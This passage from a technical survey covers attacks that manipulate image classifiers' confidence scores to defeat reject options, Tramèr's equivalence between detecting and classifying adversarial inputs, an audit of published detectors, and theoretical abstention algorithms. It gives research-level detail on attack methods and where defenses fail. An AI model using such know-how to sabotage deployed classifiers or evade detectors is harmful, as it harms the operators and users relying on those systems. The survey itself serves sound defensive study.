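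Ensembles helped against very small perturbations. With white-box access and a budget of 0.0005, AURC rose to 26.9% for one ResNet50, 17.7% for an ensemble of three and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At a budget of 0.005, the difference was much smaller, with 55.5% for one network and 51.1% for ten.

At a budget of 0.005, ACE did more damage to MC dropout indirectly, by lowering or raising the softmax confidence of a single run without dropout, than by directly attacking the dropout score that the system used. For MobileNetV2, the AURC was 62.3% with the indirect attack and 58.8% with the direct one. A defender who tests only the direct attack could therefore overestimate the robustness of the confidence score.

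SelectiveNet trains an extra output to decide which inputs to accept. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 that accepted 64.8% of the clean images. At that coverage, ACE raised the selective risk from 0.12% to 7.5% when it targeted the extra output and to 8.0% when it targeted the softmax confidence. Under attack, the system accepted nearly every mistake the network made, since the network misclassified 5.2% of all images and accepting all of those would give a selective risk of 5.2/64.8, or about 8.0%.

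### How much damage a fixed label allows

ACE cannot create new mistakes, so the share of inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong can never exceed the network's ordinary error rate. This limit still allows many accepted errors on ImageNet, but it allows them on at most 1% of inputs in an easier task where the network is 99% accurate. An attack that changes labels has no such limit, and Stutz and colleagues found that it can get a wrong answer accepted for almost every image.

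Leaving the predicted labels unchanged has other advantages for the attacker. The perturbation doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, so it can be smaller, and even a partly successful attack worsens the ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv also argue that the attack is hard to notice. They imagine a lender that approves the applicants its network is most confident will repay. A saboteur could use ACE to get bad borrowers approved without changing the network's overall accuracy, which the lender monitors.

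This seems too pessimistic about the lender. A company that uses a reject option can also monitor errors among the answers it accepts, and ACE sharply increases those errors. The lender would see more defaults than it expected, though perhaps only after months. But ACE would not change robust error with rejection, because it creates no new mistakes and the metric doesn't count forced rejections.

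### Does the attacker need the true labels?

ACE raises the network's confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, so the attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks. The label-changing attack also uses the true class, but whenever the network is right, the attacker can use its prediction instead. This doesn't work for ACE, because every prediction would then count as correct.

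The objection has little force when attackers submit their own inputs, since someone who forges a check knows that it is forged. It has more force when the attacker tampers with thousands of other people's images, but a second classifier may find enough of the target's errors. Suppose the target gets 100 of 2,000 images wrong, and the attacker's own classifier is also 95% accurate but makes its mistakes independently. Treating every disagreement as an error by the target would flag about 95 of the 100 real errors, along with about 95 images that the target got right. Raising the confidence on these 190 images and lowering it on the rest could give a selective risk of 50% among the most confident answers, ten times the ordinary error rate. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a real attacker would find fewer of the target's errors.

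Some attackers don't care whether the network's answer is correct, so they don't need the true label. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attacker could raise the network's confidence whenever it predicts that a loan applicant will repay. The most general version of this attack raises the confidence in every answer. Attackers have since applied label-free attacks to vision-language models.

### Four calibration attacks

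Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four ways of changing confidence while keeping the predicted label k:

- An underconfidence attack minimizes the gap between the confidence in k and in the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack minimizes 1 − pₖ.
- A maximum miscalibration attack uses the overconfidence attack on wrong answers and the underconfidence attack on correct ones, as ACE does.
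- A random confidence attack picks a target between 1/K and 1 for each image, where K is the number of classes, and moves the confidence toward it.

Only maximum miscalibration requires the true labels. Unlike ACE, all four attacks take many small steps, each of which must bring the confidence closer to the goal without changing the predicted label. The white-box versions use PGD. The black-box versions use Square Attack, a random search that needs the network's confidence scores but not its gradients.

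The results below are for the black-box attacks on a ResNet-50 that was 88.1% accurate on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins.

| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 |
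| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 |

The maximum miscalibration attack could in theory raise the calibration error of a network with accuracy q and K classes to 1 − q/K. Each wrong answer would have a confidence of 1 and contribute a gap of 1, while each correct answer would have a confidence of about 1/K and contribute a gap of 1 − 1/K. Here the limit is 0.991, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to reach it to the limited number of steps.

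The overconfidence attack may be one of the worst for a system with a threshold, even though it looks the least harmful by calibration error. If the average confidence is 99.6%, at most about 4% of the images can have a confidence below 0.9. The network misclassifies 11.9% of all images, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept at least about two-thirds of its mistakes. The attack effectively disables the reject option, and the attacker doesn't need any true labels. It does less damage than ACE in one respect, because the system also accepts nearly all the correct answers, so selective risk stays close to the network's ordinary error rate.

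Underconfidence attacks needed fewer queries. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images to which the ResNet-50 gave a confidence of about 90%. Lowering the confidence by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it by ten points took 36.5. Part of the difference comes from measuring confidence as a probability. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% requires a change of 0.8 in the logit, but going from 90% to 99% requires 2.4. For images that started at 80%, the ResNet-50 figures were closer, at 6.5 and 9.8 queries. The figures for a vision transformer were 8.8 and 55.8, a difference too large for the probability scale alone to explain.

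The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones, although this depended on the attacker's access. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on frequency patterns in images separated ordinary black-box Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00, but for the overconfidence version its AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. Against the white-box overconfidence attack it reached 0.94, and on a dataset of German traffic signs it detected all the white-box calibration attacks about as well as ordinary PGD.

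### Does adversarial training help?

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on one EfficientNet whose training included adversarial examples. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, its AURC rose to 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. At 0.005, it did slightly worse than the ordinary version, with an AURC of 57.0% compared with 55.3%. They concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. But the training method they tested, AdvProp, uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so this result is weak evidence about networks trained to resist attacks.

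Obadinma and colleagues had more encouraging results with PGD-based adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ResNet-50's calibration error under the maximum miscalibration attack from 0.606 to 0.431, but also lowered accuracy from 88% to 79%. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the error fell from 0.397 to 0.079. Galil and El-Yaniv had suggested training on ACE itself, and Obadinma and colleagues similarly trained on their own calibration attacks. For ResNet-50, this worked less well than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets.

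Among the defenses, a rescaling method that raises low confidence scores most often had the lowest calibration error after the attack. It works because an accurate network is usually right, so most low scores under attack belong to correct answers. The method is of little use to a selective classifier. If the rescaling preserves the order of the scores, the risk-coverage curve stays the same, and a system with a fixed threshold would accept more errors.

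Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench on 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when it is spread evenly over K classes. They used PGD, without true labels, for both an overconfidence attack, which pushes the network toward complete confidence in its predicted class, and an underconfidence attack, which pushes it toward equal confidence in every class. An image's uncertainty span is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the two attacks can reach.

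They also offer a theoretical argument that adversarial training makes networks underconfident. Consider two classes, and let z be the true probability of the first class for a given input. Ordinary training on enough data leads the network to predict z. Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the predicted probability of the correct class by β. If the network predicts α on the clean input, the average loss becomes

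−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

which is smallest at α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should predict 0.74 instead of 0.9. Ledda and colleagues argue that an overconfidence attack then has further to go. An underconfidence attack is also harder, because uncertainty peaks at the decision boundary and adversarial training makes it difficult to reach. The argument covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and they describe it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

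In the experiments, most of the networks were indeed underconfident on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average uncertainty span of the 14 networks with reliable results ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. The overconfidence attack made four of the eight ImageNet networks overconfident on average, but only a few of the CIFAR-10 networks. Ledda and colleagues conclude that operators can rely on existing adversarially trained networks and don't need a special defense against these attacks.

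The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. An operator usually sets the threshold by looking at clean data, so an underconfident network will get a lower threshold, and a wrong answer will need less confidence to be accepted. A narrow span can also mean that the network is unsure about everything. One small network had the second-narrowest span on CIFAR-10 and was the most underconfident on clean images. Neither the span nor the calibration error measures whether the attack gives wrong answers more confidence than right ones, which is what an operator needs to know.

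Ledda and colleagues came closest to measuring this with images from classes that the networks had never seen, for which any answer is wrong. They mixed 800 such images into the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran the overconfidence attack on the 800 alone. They then measured AUROC, which here is the chance that an image from a known class gets a lower entropy than one from an unknown class. At a budget of 8/255, AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the six networks. For the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so that network was usually more certain about images from unknown classes than about those from known ones. The same network had the best AUROC on clean images and classified 64% of ordinary test images correctly under attack, only a few points below most of the others. Its only warning sign was that it had the widest uncertainty span of all the CIFAR-10 networks.

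## Whether rejecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them

Tramèr proved that rejecting perturbed images is easier than classifying them only to a limited extent. Many researchers have built detectors, which are selective classifiers that reject inputs they judge to be adversarial, because noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than working out what it showed before the adversary changed it. But Tramèr showed that a detector for perturbations of size ε is about as hard to build as a classifier for perturbations of size ε/2, unless slow classifiers are easier to build than fast ones. This result uses the robust error with rejection, which doesn't penalize rejecting a perturbed input.

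Suppose one team announces a CIFAR-10 classifier that is 90% accurate under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and another announces a detector whose robust error with rejection is only 10% at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the classifier, because the best one trained without extra data scored about 79% at 4/255 in 2022. Tramèr's theorems imply that they should doubt the detector just as much.

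### A robust detector gives a slow classifier

Suppose a detector has a clean error of α, counting rejections as errors, and a robust error with rejection of β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem turns it into a classifier that never rejects, with a clean error of at most α and a standard robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return the same label.
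2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To prove this, take a clean input x with label y on which the detector is robust, so that it answers x correctly and accepts no error within ε. An adversary moves x to z, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, it must return y, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is sure to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find another accepted input z′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

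d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for z′ is also y. The classifier is therefore right at distance ε/2 whenever the detector is robust at distance ε. Its clean error can't be higher than the detector's, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. In the three-bit repetition code, a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver can detect the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearer codeword, which works only if a single bit flipped. If one flip turns 000 into 001, the receiver correctly picks 000, but if two flips turn it into 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111.

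In this comparison, the codewords are the clean inputs, and the distance is the number of flipped bits. A detector that accepts only 000 and 111 is robust at ε = 2. When the slow classifier receives 001, it searches the words one flip away, which are 000, 011 and 101. Of these, the detector accepts only 000, so the classifier outputs 0.

The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. For certain artificial tasks, any classifier with a low clean error must have a robust error of at least β at some distance ε. The theorem implies that any detector with an equally low clean error must have a robust error with rejection of at least β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Limits that depend on computing time don't carry over, because the classifier in the theorem may be extremely slow.

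### A robust classifier gives a slow detector

Conversely, Tramèr's other theorem shows how to turn a classifier into a detector. If the classifier has a standard robust error of β at distance ε/2, the detector's clean error and its robust error with rejection at distance ε are both at most β. The detector accepts an input if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it, and rejects it otherwise.

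Suppose the classifier assigns the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of a clean input x. The detector then accepts x and returns y. If an adversary could find an input z within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of z. But the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to give it two different labels, which is impossible.

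With the three-bit repetition code, a majority vote is a classifier that is still correct after one bit is flipped. The slow detector built from this classifier accepts 000 and 111, because no single flip changes their majority, and rejects the other six words.

Unlike the slow classifier, the slow detector can be much less accurate on clean inputs than the system it came from. It answers a clean image correctly only when the classifier labels that image correctly under every perturbation within ε/2, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench classified 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.7% under attack at 8/255. A slow detector built from it for perturbations of 16/255 would answer at most 73.7% of clean images correctly. It would reject at least 20% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly,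 far more than the 1% rule of Stutz and colleagues allows.

A system that rejects an input whenever its certifier fails, like those Lorenz and colleagues attacked, is a fast version of this detector. Certifiers fail on some robust inputs, so the fast version rejects more inputs than necessary.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the detector-to-classifier theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, Tramèr worked out the robust accuracy with rejection, which is one minus the robust error with rejection, and compared it with the accuracy of the best available classifier at half the budget. Many of the papers gave only a false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs rejected, and a false-negative rate, the share of adversarial inputs missed. In those cases Tramèr used the bound

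robust error with rejection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error

For one CIFAR-10 detector, the three terms were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy with rejection was at least 56%. The bound counts some inputs twice, so the implied accuracy may be higher.

The table shows the eight results on CIFAR-10.

| Year of detector | Distance | Detector's budget | Robust accuracy with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
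|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| 2017 | ℓ2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| 2019 | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| 2021 | ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| 2018 | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| 2019 | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

If the result in the third row were correct, a slow classifier could get 75% of images right at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, where the best existing classifier got 30%. Across CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. Tramèr describes all 12 as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, which is a little too strong, because the gap was under ten percentage points for three of them. One of those three, an ImageNet detector, implied 7% accuracy against an existing best of 5%. The gap was at least 11 points for the other nine.

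The main reason for the implausible results is that most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, although a paper that tests a fixed attack does not necessarily claim anything about other attacks. Adaptive attacks can also be too weak. One paper did test its detector with adaptive attacks on MNIST, using an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, and reported numbers that imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 74%. That budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an adversary could usually replace one digit with another. No detector can withstand that, so the attacks must have missed perturbations that work.

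The audit shows that the reported result would be as remarkable as a breakthrough in robust classification, which none of the papers claimed. It doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, but other researchers later broke several of them.

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so the comparison figures are out of date. The method behind the CIFAR-10 column scores 64.6% on RobustBench at 8/255 without extra real images, nine points below the current leader. The 75.3% in Bunzel's collection belongs to a model that RobustBench now lists at 73.1%, after a stronger attack. RobustBench ranks these models only at 8/255, so its scores can't directly replace the figures at half budgets. But a gain of about nine points would not close the gaps of 22 and 36 points in the last two rows. The 96% in the fifth row also remains implausible, since no model on the leaderboard scores that high even on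 clean images.

The same check is useful for newer detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds a detector to adversarially trained classifiers and tests them together with an adaptive attack. Counting detected attacks as correct, one classifier's robust accuracy rose from 55.9% to 83.1%, and another's rose from 6.8% to 77.4%. If the detector rarely rejects clean images, the second result implies that a slow search using that classifier could classify about 77% of images correctly at half the budget, although the classifier alone gets 7% right at the full budget. This is possible, since accuracy rises as the budget shrinks, but independent researchers should attack the detector before anyone relies on it.

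Certificates are proofs, so they avoid the problem of weak attacks. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector, which comes with a proof that every perturbed version of an input is either rejected or classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255. The detector also runs fast, unlike the one in the theorem.

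Tramèr takes the close match as evidence that, with current techniques, a detector can handle about twice the perturbation budget of a classifier, but the match involves only one pair of systems on one dataset. The theorems are also less informative about certificates, because a program with unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget.

### Are slow classifiers easier to build?

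The audit is a reason for doubt only if a slow robust classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. The classifier in the theorem is very slow. To search within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, it may have to check up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images, because each of the 3,072 color values can take up to nine values. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it might not find an accepted image.

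Tramèr argues that robust classification is limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the networks fail because they don't generalize to new images. For one artificial task, other researchers proved that robust classification needs more data no matter how much computation is available. The slow classifier also does its extra computation only after it receives an input, which is presumably less useful than unlimited computation during training.

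Progress since then complicates this argument, because computation can partly substitute for real data, at least during training. The leading RobustBench model was trained on 300 million synthetic images but no extra real ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a diffusion model trained on the original dataset generates new images for adversarial training.

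There is less evidence that computation helps after the input arrives. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine defenses that run an optimization for each input. Some of them alter the image to remove the perturbation before classification, much as the slow classifier replaces a rejected image with a nearby accepted one. The defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long as the underlying network, but none was significantly better than the best ordinary defenses. The slowest had a reported robust accuracy of 51.0%, which fell to 3.7% under the paper's new attacks. Another took 407 times as long as its underlying network and scored 58.4%, one point less than that network alone. The largest real gain was from 0% to 33.7%, far below what adversarial training achieves.

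Slow classifiers may still work despite these nine failures. Huang and colleagues explain that a diffusion model can act as a classifier by adding noise to an image, removing the noise once for each possible class, and picking the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. These classifiers have shown some robustness, but they are too slow for a full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet. RobustBench excludes defenses that optimize for each input because they are hard to evaluate, so its ranking doesn't show whether slow classifiers do better.

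Experiments on language models provide some evidence that extra computation improves robustness. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computation reasoning before they answered. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often, in many cases almost never, even though the models had no adversarial training for the tasks. But Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning makes a model less robust if the attacker can access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most in models already robust from training. These attacks differ from small perturbations of an image, so the results don't refute Tramèr's premise for image classifiers, but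 they make it less safe to assume in general.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for one artificial task, computing after the input arrives can beat every fixed model. Each correct answer is itself a harder question, and answering it takes steps that cannot run in parallel. An attacker feeds a model's answers back to it until it fails, and encrypts the questions so that the hard ones look ordinary. A fixed model eventually runs out of precomputed answers, but a defender who keeps computing can still respond.

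The task is generative, so a question can have many correct answers. An earlier version of the work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), proved that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification but not for every generative task. In classification, a disagreement between two systems reveals an error because two different labels can't both be right, whereas two different generated answers may both be correct. Gluch and colleagues also let the attacker submit any input and limit everyone's computation, so Tramèr's theorems don't apply to their setting.

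### Perturbations that the theorems don't cover

The detector-to-classifier proof needs the triangle inequality, which some measures of perturbation size don't satisfy. An adversarial patch is a small block of pixels that an adversary can change completely, and researchers usually measure it by the number of pixels in the block. Suppose an adversary places two 5 × 5 patches in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image. Each patch has 25 pixels, so the triangle inequality would require a single patch covering both to have at most 50, but the smallest square that covers both is the whole image, which has 1,024. A detector that withstands patches of 50 pixels might therefore accept and misclassify the image with two patches, and the slow classifier might find that image in its search. Tramèr leaves open whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying patched images.

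The classifier-to-detector proof also needs a point halfway between the original input and the perturbed one. Such a point always exists under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances but not under some other metrics, although Tramèr states the theorem for any metric. If an input is a single bit, for example, no input lies halfway between 0 and 1. A classifier that reads the bit makes no errors at distance ½, but the detector built from it never rejects, so it fails when an adversary flips the bit. The theorems also don't show how much abstaining helps against adversaries who can move an input a long way in some directions.

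### The cost in clean answers

An operator can make any selective classifier more robust by rejecting more inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) studied the resulting tradeoff for two classes. Their nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the system misclassifies or rejects, and their adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. They proved that if the decision boundary stays fixed and the abstain region grows, the nominal error rises and the adversarial error falls, wherever the region lies.

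Enlarging the rejection region raises the nominal error by the share of clean inputs that the system used to classify correctly and now rejects. It lowers the adversarial error by the share of perturbed inputs that the system used to accept and misclassify and now rejects. Both changes are strict if neither share is zero.

The theorem only compares an abstain region with a larger one that contains it. In an example from Al Makdah and colleagues, each input is a single positive number x, and the two equally common classes have densities 1.5 exp(−1.5x) and 0.5 exp(−0.5x). The adversary changes the rates 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.7. With a decision boundary at 1.1, the errors are:

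| Abstain region | Nominal error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Both regions lose the same number of clean answers, but rejecting inputs on both sides of the boundary prevents more accepted errors. An operator can therefore reduce the adversarial error without losing more clean answers by moving a badly placed region. The theorem also doesn't rule out improving both errors by moving the decision boundary, as better training might. Al Makdah and colleagues saw the same tradeoff on MNIST, where raising the confidence threshold increased the nominal error and reduced the adversarial error for all four classifiers they tested.

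### What a reject option can buy

If rejecting a perturbed input doesn't count as an error and computation is unlimited, a reject option doubles the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget that a system can withstand at a given robust error. The resulting gain in accuracy depends on how quickly a classifier gets worse as the budget grows. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's audit has a robust accuracy of about 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255 and 65% at 8/255. The slow detector built from it would therefore have a robust accuracy with rejection of about 85% at 4/255, a gain of 6 points over the classifier, and 79% at 8/255, a gain of 14. However, the detector for 8/255 would correctly classify only 79% of clean images, compared with about 88% for the classifier. For the certified systems, which are both fast, rejection raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 33% to 37%.

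The factor of two shrinks if some rejections count as errors. Suppose that rejecting an input perturbed by up to α₀ε is as bad as misclassifying it, as with the step cost of Chen and colleagues. If both constructions use a search radius of (1 − α₀)ε/2 instead of ε/2, the same arguments show that, for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, a detector for budget ε is equivalent to a classifier for budget (1 + α₀)ε/2, again ignoring computation. The reject option then multiplies the budget the system can withstand by 2/(1 + α₀). That budget is only a third larger than a classifier's if rejections count as errors for perturbations of up to ε/2, and no larger if they always count as errors.

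## Adversaries not limited to small perturbations

Doubling the perturbation budget doesn't help against an adversary who can make changes of any size. People who post banned explicit images, for example, don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that these people use conspicuous tricks, such as laying a large colored rectangle over the image.

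No classifier that always answers can be accurate on arbitrary inputs, but one that can abstain may still avoid errors on the inputs it accepts. Theorists have proved this in several models, which differ in what the adversary can do and what information the system has.

### Unlimited moves in a random direction

A network represents an image as a list of n numbers, called features, just before it computes its logits. A tiny change to the pixels can move the features a long way. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) bases its random feature subspace model on this effect. In this model, the adversary can move the features any distance, but only within a randomly drawn subspace of k dimensions (a line if k = 1). The adversary knows the network, the true label and the subspace, but the system does not know the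 subspace.

Every classifier that cannot reject inputs is provably vulnerable, however well separated the classes are. For at least one class, a move in a random direction from nearly any input can reach a wrong label with a probability of almost one half or more.

To prove this, take a ball in feature space so large that nearly all the data lie close to its center. At least one class fills no more than half of the ball. For a clean input of that class, a ball of the same size centered on the input covers almost the same space, so nearly half or more of its volume has a wrong label. Picking a random point in this ball amounts to picking a random direction and then a distance, so nearly half or more of all directions must lead to a wrong label at some distance. An adversary who can move both ways along a line does even better against a flat decision boundary, because every line that isn't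 parallel to the boundary crosses it.

A thresholded nearest-neighbor rule avoids this problem. It finds the training example whose features are closest to the input's, returns that example's label if the distance is below τ, and abstains otherwise. The rule accepts only inputs in small balls around the training examples, and a random line is very unlikely to hit a small ball in a space with many dimensions. Let r be the distance from the clean input to the nearest training example of another class, and m the number of training examples. If τ is much smaller than r√(1 − k/n), the main term in the bound on the chance of an accepted error is

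m · (Cτ / (r√(1 − k/n)))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C is a constant. With 512 features, a single line and a fraction of one half inside the parentheses, this is m/2⁵¹¹, which is negligible for any training set.

The rule also has to classify clean inputs. Balcan and colleagues proved that it rarely abstains on them if nearly all of each class lies in dense clusters of radius τ/2, because each cluster is then likely to contain a training example. The clusters must therefore be small compared with the gaps between classes.

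They tested the nearest-neighbor rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and one random line per image. A linear classifier on the same features had an error of 100% under attack. With features from a network trained with labels and τ = 2, the nearest-neighbor rule had an error of 33.4%, far above what the formula gives for well-separated classes. After they deleted every training example within distance 2 of another class, the error fell to 4.8%, and the rule abstained on 3.3% of clean images. With features learned without labels, the same settings gave an error of 3.1%, but the rule abstained on half of the clean images.

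### Why abstaining helps so much in this model

Tramèr proved that rejecting perturbed inputs is not much easier than classifying them, yet in this model abstaining makes the difference between near-certain success and failure. The results are compatible because Tramèr's theorems concern the worst perturbation within a distance, while this model averages over random subspaces. If the adversary could choose the direction as well as the distance, they could move the features onto a training example of another class, and the nearest-neighbor rule would fail too.

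The advantage also disappears if the system is given the subspace. It could then imitate Tramèr's slow classifier by searching every point the adversary could have started from and returning the label that the nearest-neighbor rule gives to any point it accepts. The clean input is one of the points searched, so if the rule accepts it and is robust for this subspace, every accepted point has the right label. A classifier that never abstains would then be just as robust. Without the subspace, the system would have to search in every direction and would find accepted points of every class.

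The assumption of a random direction probably doesn't hold for deep networks, because an attacker with white-box access uses gradients to choose a direction that leads to a wrong class. Balcan and colleagues allow the attacker some choice. If no subspace is more than κ times as likely as under a uniform draw, the error bound grows by a factor of about κ. But this does not cover an attacker who aims at a particular training example. An attacker who controls 3,072 color values may also be able to steer the features in many dimensions at once, and the bound becomes useless as k approaches n. The 4.8% error is therefore not evidence of robustness to PGD on the pixels. Balcan and colleagues describe their model as an abstraction and suggest that it may also suit changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which have few degrees of freedom.

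### Arbitrary test inputs in a batch

Goldwasser and colleagues drop all restrictions on how the adversary can change an input. The system first trains a classifier h on n labeled examples. An adversary who knows h then replaces any number of the n test inputs with arbitrary inputs. The system receives the whole unlabeled test set before deciding where to abstain.

It needs the whole set because an adversary can find one input that h misclassifies and submit it a thousand times. Each copy may look ordinary, but a thousand of them together are suspicious. The Rejectron algorithm uses this as follows:

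1. Among the classifiers of the chosen type that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
2. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the test set, stop.
3. Otherwise, abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 1.

The proof assumes that some classifier of the chosen type labels every input correctly. That classifier agrees with h on the training examples, so it is a candidate in step 1. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set and the algorithm did not abstain on those inputs, it would not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it should rarely abstain on new inputs from the same source.

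How rarely depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible combination. For a threshold on a line, d = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of accepted errors in the test set and the share of the original test inputs on which the system would abstain are both at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6%. Learning without an adversary has an error of order d/n, ignoring logarithms, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the square root is unavoidable here. They can't limit how often the classifier abstains on the altered inputs, because the right response may be to abstain on all of them.

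They also ran an experiment on handwritten letters, in which half of the test set was ordinary letters and half was near-copies of one misclassified image per letter. SelectiveNet, which judges each input separately, rejected 21% of ordinary letters and only 24% of the attacked test set, and it misclassified the copies it accepted. A simplified version of their method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on those that look like test images. For a suitable threshold, it misclassified few of the inputs it accepted and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. But thousands of near-identical images are easy to spot, and the theorem does not cover the simplified version.

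Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead charge a fixed cost c for every abstention, as in Chow's rule. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training labels, and chooses its abstentions to minimize the loss if the worst of these turned out to be the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most

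c · (share of inputs altered) + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

If c = 0.1, the adversary alters 20% of the inputs, and the other numbers are unchanged, this comes to 2.4%. A system that was told which inputs were altered and abstained on exactly those would still have a loss of 2%. The lower bound with the square root doesn't apply, because Kalai and Kanade limit the total loss on this test set rather than the abstention rate on unaltered inputs. If the adversary alters every input, however slightly, the guarantee is no better than abstaining on everything.

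### Do deep networks meet these conditions?

The bounds are useful only if d is much smaller than n. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and as many test images, both bounds exceed 100% once d is above about 1,500. Deep networks have millions of weights, and their VC dimension is typically in the millions or higher. Large networks are also a problem for the algorithm itself, because a network large enough to memorize the training images could probably agree with h on all of them and disagree on almost every test image. Rejectron would then abstain on nearly everything. A smaller network would improve the bounds but be less likely to contain a perfect classifier.

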